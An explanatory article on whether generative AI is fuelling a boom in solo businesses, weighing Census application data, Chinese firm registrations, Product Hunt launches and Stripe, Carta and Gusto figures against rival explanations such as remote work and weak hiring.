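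Starting a business doesn't always mean leaving a firm. An engineer who keeps a salaried job and consults at weekends may file for an identification number and appear in the nonemployer statistics. *Business owners and the self-employed* (Goetz, Hyatt and colleagues, 2025) links Census records on businesses and jobs to track how many people move between self-employment and salaried work and how many do both at once.

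### Who is starting them

Palagashvili compared four sectors with high AI exposure (professional services, information, education, and finance and insurance) with two less exposed ones (construction and wholesale trade). She also compared the ten most exposed occupations with the ten least exposed, such as roofers and cement masons.

| Measure | Period | High AI exposure | Low AI exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
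| Applications without signs of hiring, by sector | Early 2024 to early 2026 | +26.8% | –0.4% |
| Solo self-employment, by sector | After the start of 2024 | +7.9% | –2.1% |
| Solo self-employment, by occupation | 2022–2023 to 2025 | +20% | About 0% |

The two groups of sectors had moved closely together through the end of 2023. High-propensity applications in the exposed sectors fell by 6.4% between early 2024 and early 2026, so the growth came from people who didn't expect to hire soon. Among management analysts, many of whom are consultants, the share working for themselves without staff rose from 5.6% to 7.0%.

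It makes sense that applications rose faster than self-employment, because applications measure how many people try to start a business in a given period, while the survey measures how many are self-employed at the time. A jump in new businesses raises the total only gradually, as in the German trades after 2004. Palagashvili finds it reassuring that two independent sources show change in the same direction, though she calls her results descriptive.

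The choice of comparison sectors may make the difference look larger than it is. *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) covers applications of every kind in 19 sectors between October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared, and March 2026. The table shows eight of these sectors. A higher score means AI can do or help with more of the sector's work.

| Sector | AI exposure score | Change in applications |
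|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 2.04 | +6.7% |
| Professional services | 1.71 | +45.8% |
| Education | 1.34 | +29.0% |
| Information | 1.11 | +38.3% |
| Health care | 0.59 | +31.8% |
| Wholesale trade | 0.33 | –18.0% |
| Construction | –1.10 | +7.1% |
| Hotels and restaurants | –1.12 | +14.3% |

The comparison group included wholesale trade, which did worse than any other sector. Replacing it with hotels and restaurants would probably have shown a smaller gap. Finance, the most exposed sector, grew no faster than construction. Professional services accounted for about 80% of the extra monthly applications in Palagashvili's four exposed sectors. That sector includes engineering consultancies as well as lawyers, accountants and designers, but Gallacher's figures don't separate them.

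Across all 19 sectors, each extra point of exposure was associated with about 15 percentage points more growth. The relationship appeared briefly in early 2023, faded, returned in spring 2024 and kept growing. Gallacher suggests the later rise may reflect the arrival of AI agents. But the effect is too small to distinguish from zero when averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, and a comparison of states with different AI exposure showed nothing significant.

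Gallacher's estimates imply that, in a sector as exposed to AI as professional services, total business applications rose by about 39% while applications that mentioned planned wages fell by about 9%, a gap of 48 percentage points. In a sector with construction's low exposure, total applications fell by about 3% and those that mentioned planned wages fell by about 40%, a gap of 36 points. Plans to hire have therefore become rarer even where AI can do little of the work. AI may explain why more people start consultancies than building businesses, but something else probably explains much of the general move away from hiring.

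Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reported that Nasdaq's new research institute also linked the surge to generative AI and coding agents. Nasdaq used the same Census data on business applications as Palagashvili and Gallacher, so its result does not independently confirm theirs.

Better evidence that AI increases the number of new firms comes from China. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses the registrations of more than 12 million firms founded between 2021 and 2024. It divides the country into cells of about five square kilometres and, within each city, compares cells that had produced at least one AI patent application between 2010 and 2019 with cells that had produced none. An application suggests that people there knew how to use the technology.

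After ChatGPT's release, those cells gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. Nationally, that is about 51,000 extra firms a quarter, or 6.0% of all new firms. When Cai and colleagues sorted the cells by patents in other fields instead, the effect largely disappeared, so general inventiveness doesn't explain it. The total would be too high if some founders simply registered in a technology district instead of a few streets away, though the researchers report tests meant to address such spillovers.

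All of the increase came from small firms, while the number of new large ones fell. But "small" means registered capital below one million yuan (about $140,000), and such a firm can have a dozen employees. The new firms had smaller founding teams and fewer shareholders than before, and more of their founders were starting a business for the first time. This supports the idea that AI lowers the smallest workable size of a business, but it doesn't show that the size has fallen to one person.

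### Other explanations for the surge

Remote work is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. When Gallacher divided the economy into 82 narrower industries, AI exposure on its own predicted faster growth in applications. When he added the share of jobs in each industry that people can do from home, that share was a strong predictor and AI exposure no longer made a detectable difference.

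Gallacher replies that remote work and exposure to AI can't really be separated, because work done on a computer is usually both easy to do at home and open to AI. That overlap also means his data can't distinguish an AI boom from a remote-work boom. The timing fits AI better, since remote work took off in 2020 and the sectors diverged in 2024. But remote work could have had a delayed effect. Clients who got used to dealing with employees they never met may have become more willing to hire outsiders, and some employees may have left when their companies called them back to the office.

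Weak hiring could also push people into working for themselves. Job postings in the most AI-exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and then fell. Palagashvili recalled students who told her they had failed to find a job, or hadn't bothered to apply, and planned to start something of their own. If many people are doing this, a rise in solo businesses is partly a sign of trouble, as in Ide and Talamàs's model, where a weak form of AI pushes some workers out of firms and lowers their incomes. This explanation fits management analysts less well, because their total employment kept growing while the solo share rose.

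Online platforms explain some of the earlier growth. Taxi and limousine services added nearly 122,000 nonemployers in 2023, according to the Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025). That was a fifth of that year's increase. Many of these drivers probably work through an app that sets the fare, so they aren't independent practitioners, and app driving can't explain the boom in consultancies.

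A reader of the economics blog Noahpinion pointed to legal changes, including the Obamacare health insurance exchanges and a tax deduction for owners of unincorporated businesses. Both plausibly make it easier to leave an employer, but the exchanges opened in 2013 and the deduction began in 2018, so neither explains why some sectors pulled ahead of others in 2024.

Some applications could also be fraudulent. During the pandemic, a federal loan programme required little more than an identification number, and applications surged from businesses that were unlikely to hire. Tedeschi and colleagues argue that this isn't happening again, because the programme closed to new applicants in 2021 and nothing similar has replaced it. They also report that business registrations have risen since 2017 by roughly 40% in Australia, 70% in Finland and 80% in France. These increases abroad make an American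 subsidy or scam an unlikely cause. But more than half of that period came before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of the rise either.

The timing and the Chinese evidence both suggest that AI probably contributed to the growth in professional services after 2024, but nobody has yet measured how much of the American growth it caused.

### What the new businesses achieve

Product Hunt is a website where people launch software and other digital products, and users vote on them. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) analyses 160,143 launches between April 2020 and July 2025. Each launch lists its makers, so the researchers could tell solo products from those made by teams.

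Launches rose by 40% in the year after ChatGPT appeared, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023. By 2025, solo launches had grown nearly 90% more than team launches. The solo share rose most in fields that teams had dominated, such as financial software, which suggests that some founders used AI in place of a co-founder.

Few of these products were developed further. Before ChatGPT's release, 4.9% of solo launches received an update within a year, and afterwards only 3% did. This doesn't prove that the rest failed, since a finished product may not need an update, but it suggests that many solo makers were trying out an idea rather than building a business.

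Teams meanwhile did better at the top of the site's daily rankings.

| Products | Made by teams before ChatGPT | Made by teams after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Daily top 10 | 50% | 53% |
| Daily top 30 | 38% | 40% |

Teams' share of all launches fell by two percentage points, but their share of the top 10 rose. That increase came mainly from teams of more than three people, while products with one or two makers lost share. Similarly, in the Procter & Gamble experiment, pairs with AI produced more of the very best solutions than individuals with AI.

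The rankings can't show whether solo products got better or worse, because the number of places is fixed. The daily top 10 has 3,650 places a year, enough for one in eight launches in 2022 but only one in eleven in 2023, so a solo product could be better than its predecessors and still rank lower. A team of five may also know more people who will vote for its product. The data cover only digital products, so they are a poor guide to engineers who sell advice or electricians who repair wiring.

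Stripe, a payment processor with data on revenue, also sells Atlas, a service that sets up companies. In *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, Carey (2026) reported that 63% of the standard corporations Atlas set up in the second quarter of 2026 had a solo founder. The post ends by promoting Atlas, so Stripe has an interest in making solo founding look attractive. Its figures that make solo founding look less attractive are therefore more credible.

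The median solo company founded through Atlas in 2025 earned 23% less in its first six months than the median one founded in 2024, while revenue in the top tenth rose by 19%. Founders in the top tenth earned 61 times as much as the median founder in 2025, up from about 34 times four years earlier. If all these figures use the same measure, the ratio was about 39 in 2024, so most of the increase happened between 2024 and 2025.

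The median can fall without anyone earning less. Suppose five founders earn $1,000, $3,000, $5,000, $8,000 and $60,000. If two more people start companies and earn $500 and $2,000, the median drops from $5,000 to $3,000, although the first five earn the same as before. AI tools could lower the median this way if they attract many beginners. But more beginners would also tend to lower the revenue needed to reach the top tenth, which instead rose. The most successful solo founders therefore seem to be doing better than their predecessors.

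Carey also found that the top tenth of solo companies founded in 2022 and 2023 were about twice as likely as median companies to sell a product that depends on AI. Nearly 30% of their customers came back the following month, compared with 8% for median companies. They sold to an average of ten countries in their first month, while the median company sold to three. Repeat purchases are part of revenue, so the higher return rate describes success more than it explains it. Still, it fits the view that people working alone find it harder to find and keep customers than to make the product.

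Companies with several founders earned less than solo companies at first but overtook them later. After two years, the top tenth of multi-founder companies had 53% more revenue than the top tenth of solo companies, after allowing for investors' money. Among the top 1% of companies without outside investors, the difference was only 5%.

Those comparisons are per company. If two founders evenly split 53% more revenue than a solo founder has, each gets about 23% less than the solo founder. A person can therefore do better alone even when a team would build a bigger business, so solo founders could prosper without displacing firms.

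### Solo founders who hire

A company with one founder may still have employees. Carta, which sells software for tracking who owns a company's shares, found in its *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025) that the share of new American startups with a single founder rose from 23.7% in 2019 to 36.3% in the first half of 2025. These founders tend to hire their first employee earlier than founding teams do, perhaps because they have to pay for skills that a co-founder would have brought. Most of Carta's solo founders are better described as future employers than as independent practitioners, and the same may be true of many solo founders in Stripe's figures.

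Investors remain more willing to fund teams than solo founders. Solo founders started 30% of the startups founded in 2024 but received 14.7% of the money that startups raised that year by selling shares at an agreed price. Part of the gap may exist because some of the money went to older companies, which were less likely to have a solo founder. Some solo founders may also choose to raise less, since a founder who uses AI in place of early employees has less need for investors. Carta reports that solo founders' share of investment is growing.

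Other solo businesses pay contractors. *Behind the Boom in Solopreneurship*, by the payroll company Gusto, found that a third of new solo businesses had used at least one in 2024. Gusto's *Not So Solo* reported that about a quarter spend more than 25% of their revenue on contractors, and estimated that American nonemployers pay contractors $72.3 billion a year. That is about 4% of their receipts, or some $2,400 per business, so the typical nonemployer doesn't rely on a team of contractors. But a designer who passes a third of every project to a freelance programmer still works with someone AI hasn't replaced.

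Gusto, a payroll software company, reports that nearly half of new solo businesses started with less than $5,000 and that 77% said they made a profit in their first year. Its *Solopreneurs Thrive with Strong Salaries and Staying Power* puts average revenue for solo businesses in the information sector, many of them software developers, at about $130,000 in the first year and more than $700,000 by the fifth. The average American nonemployer takes in about $59,000. People who use payroll software for a one-person business are probably more successful than most, and the fifth-year average leaves out everyone who gave up before then. A few big earners can also pull up an average.

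There is little good evidence on how long solo businesses founded with AI survive. The surge began only in 2024, and Gallacher notes that researchers will need confidential Census records to track new firms after they open.

### Whether firms have lost work

Reports on the solo boom often compare nonemployers' receipts with gross domestic product (GDP), but this ratio is not the share of the economy that one-person businesses produce. The Census Bureau (2025) put receipts at 6.8% of GDP for 2022, a figure Fortune (2026) repeated. For 2023, the ratio was 6.4%.

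Nonemployers contribute less than 6.4% of GDP, the figure obtained by dividing their receipts by GDP. Receipts include what a business spends on materials and services, while GDP measures only value added, so the 6.4% would be correct only if nonemployers bought nothing from anybody. The same calculation for all American businesses, which had receipts of $50.0 trillion in 2023 (Census Bureau, 2025), would put their output at nearly 180% of that year's GDP of about $28 trillion.

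Comparing nonemployers' receipts with total business receipts is a better test. In 2023, nonemployers took in $1.8 trillion of the $50.0 trillion total, or 3.6%. The table compares this share with earlier years. The 2016 figure comes from the Census Bureau's *Nonemployer Statistics and County Business Patterns Data Tell the Full Story* (2018).

| Year | Nonemployers | Share of all business establishments | Share of all receipts |
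|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 15.4 million | 69% | 3.1% |
| 2016 | 24.8 million | 76% | Under 4% |
| 2023 | 30.4 million | 78% | 3.6% |

The number of nonemployers almost doubled in 26 years, but their share of receipts rose by only half a percentage point, and the changes in the cutoffs may account for some of that. Their share of value added is probably higher than 3.6%, because a consultant buys few supplies while a supermarket spends most of its revenue on stock. But these figures show no sign of a large shift of work from firms to people working alone.

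The number of nonemployers grew by 2.1% in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release, less than half as fast as in 2021 or 2022. Their sales also grew more slowly than the economy, with receipts falling from 6.8% to 6.4% of GDP, although this ratio is a bad measure of their share of the economy in any single year. About a third of the new nonemployers were in transport and warehousing, where AI exposure is low.

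All this evidence predates the surge in applications, so it can't rule out displacement since 2024. In the Hoover Institution interview, Davis asked how large the effect was for the whole economy, and Palagashvili said her study didn't answer that. Gallacher's figures allow a rough estimate. The four exposed sectors in Palagashvili's study had about 30,000 more applications in March 2026 than in October 2022, which would be about 364,000 extra a year at that rate. If every one became a solo business with average receipts of $59,000, together they would take in $21 billion a year, or 0.04% of all business receipts. Five years of such growth, with no closures, would add about 0.2 percentage points to solo businesses' share of receipts.

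This estimate assumes a generous success rate for applicants, but it leaves out existing independents who use AI to take on more work. It also measures the $21 billion against the whole economy, including oil refineries and supermarkets. The same amount would be a much larger share of consulting or design. The Census Bureau's *2023 Annual Integrated Economic Survey Nonemployer Statistics (AIES-NES)* gives revenue for employers and nonemployers by industry, so researchers can run the test for each line of work as later years appear. The Census Bureau released the employer half of the 2024 data in September 2026 (Census Bureau, 2026).

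In a survey that Palagashvili cites, more than 95% of firms that use AI said their total employment hadn't changed. Firms can lose work without cutting staff straight away, and firms that have closed don't answer surveys, but a rapid loss of work to independents would probably have led more firms to report a change.

Even a clear rise in the solo share would not show that independents are displacing firms, because some find customers whom firms never served. Fortune describes a founder named Snyder, who has no technical background and spent six months using AI coding tools to build a consulting platform for nonprofits. She is the company's only full-time employee. Her intended customers are the roughly 93% of American nonprofits that are too small to afford a human consultant.
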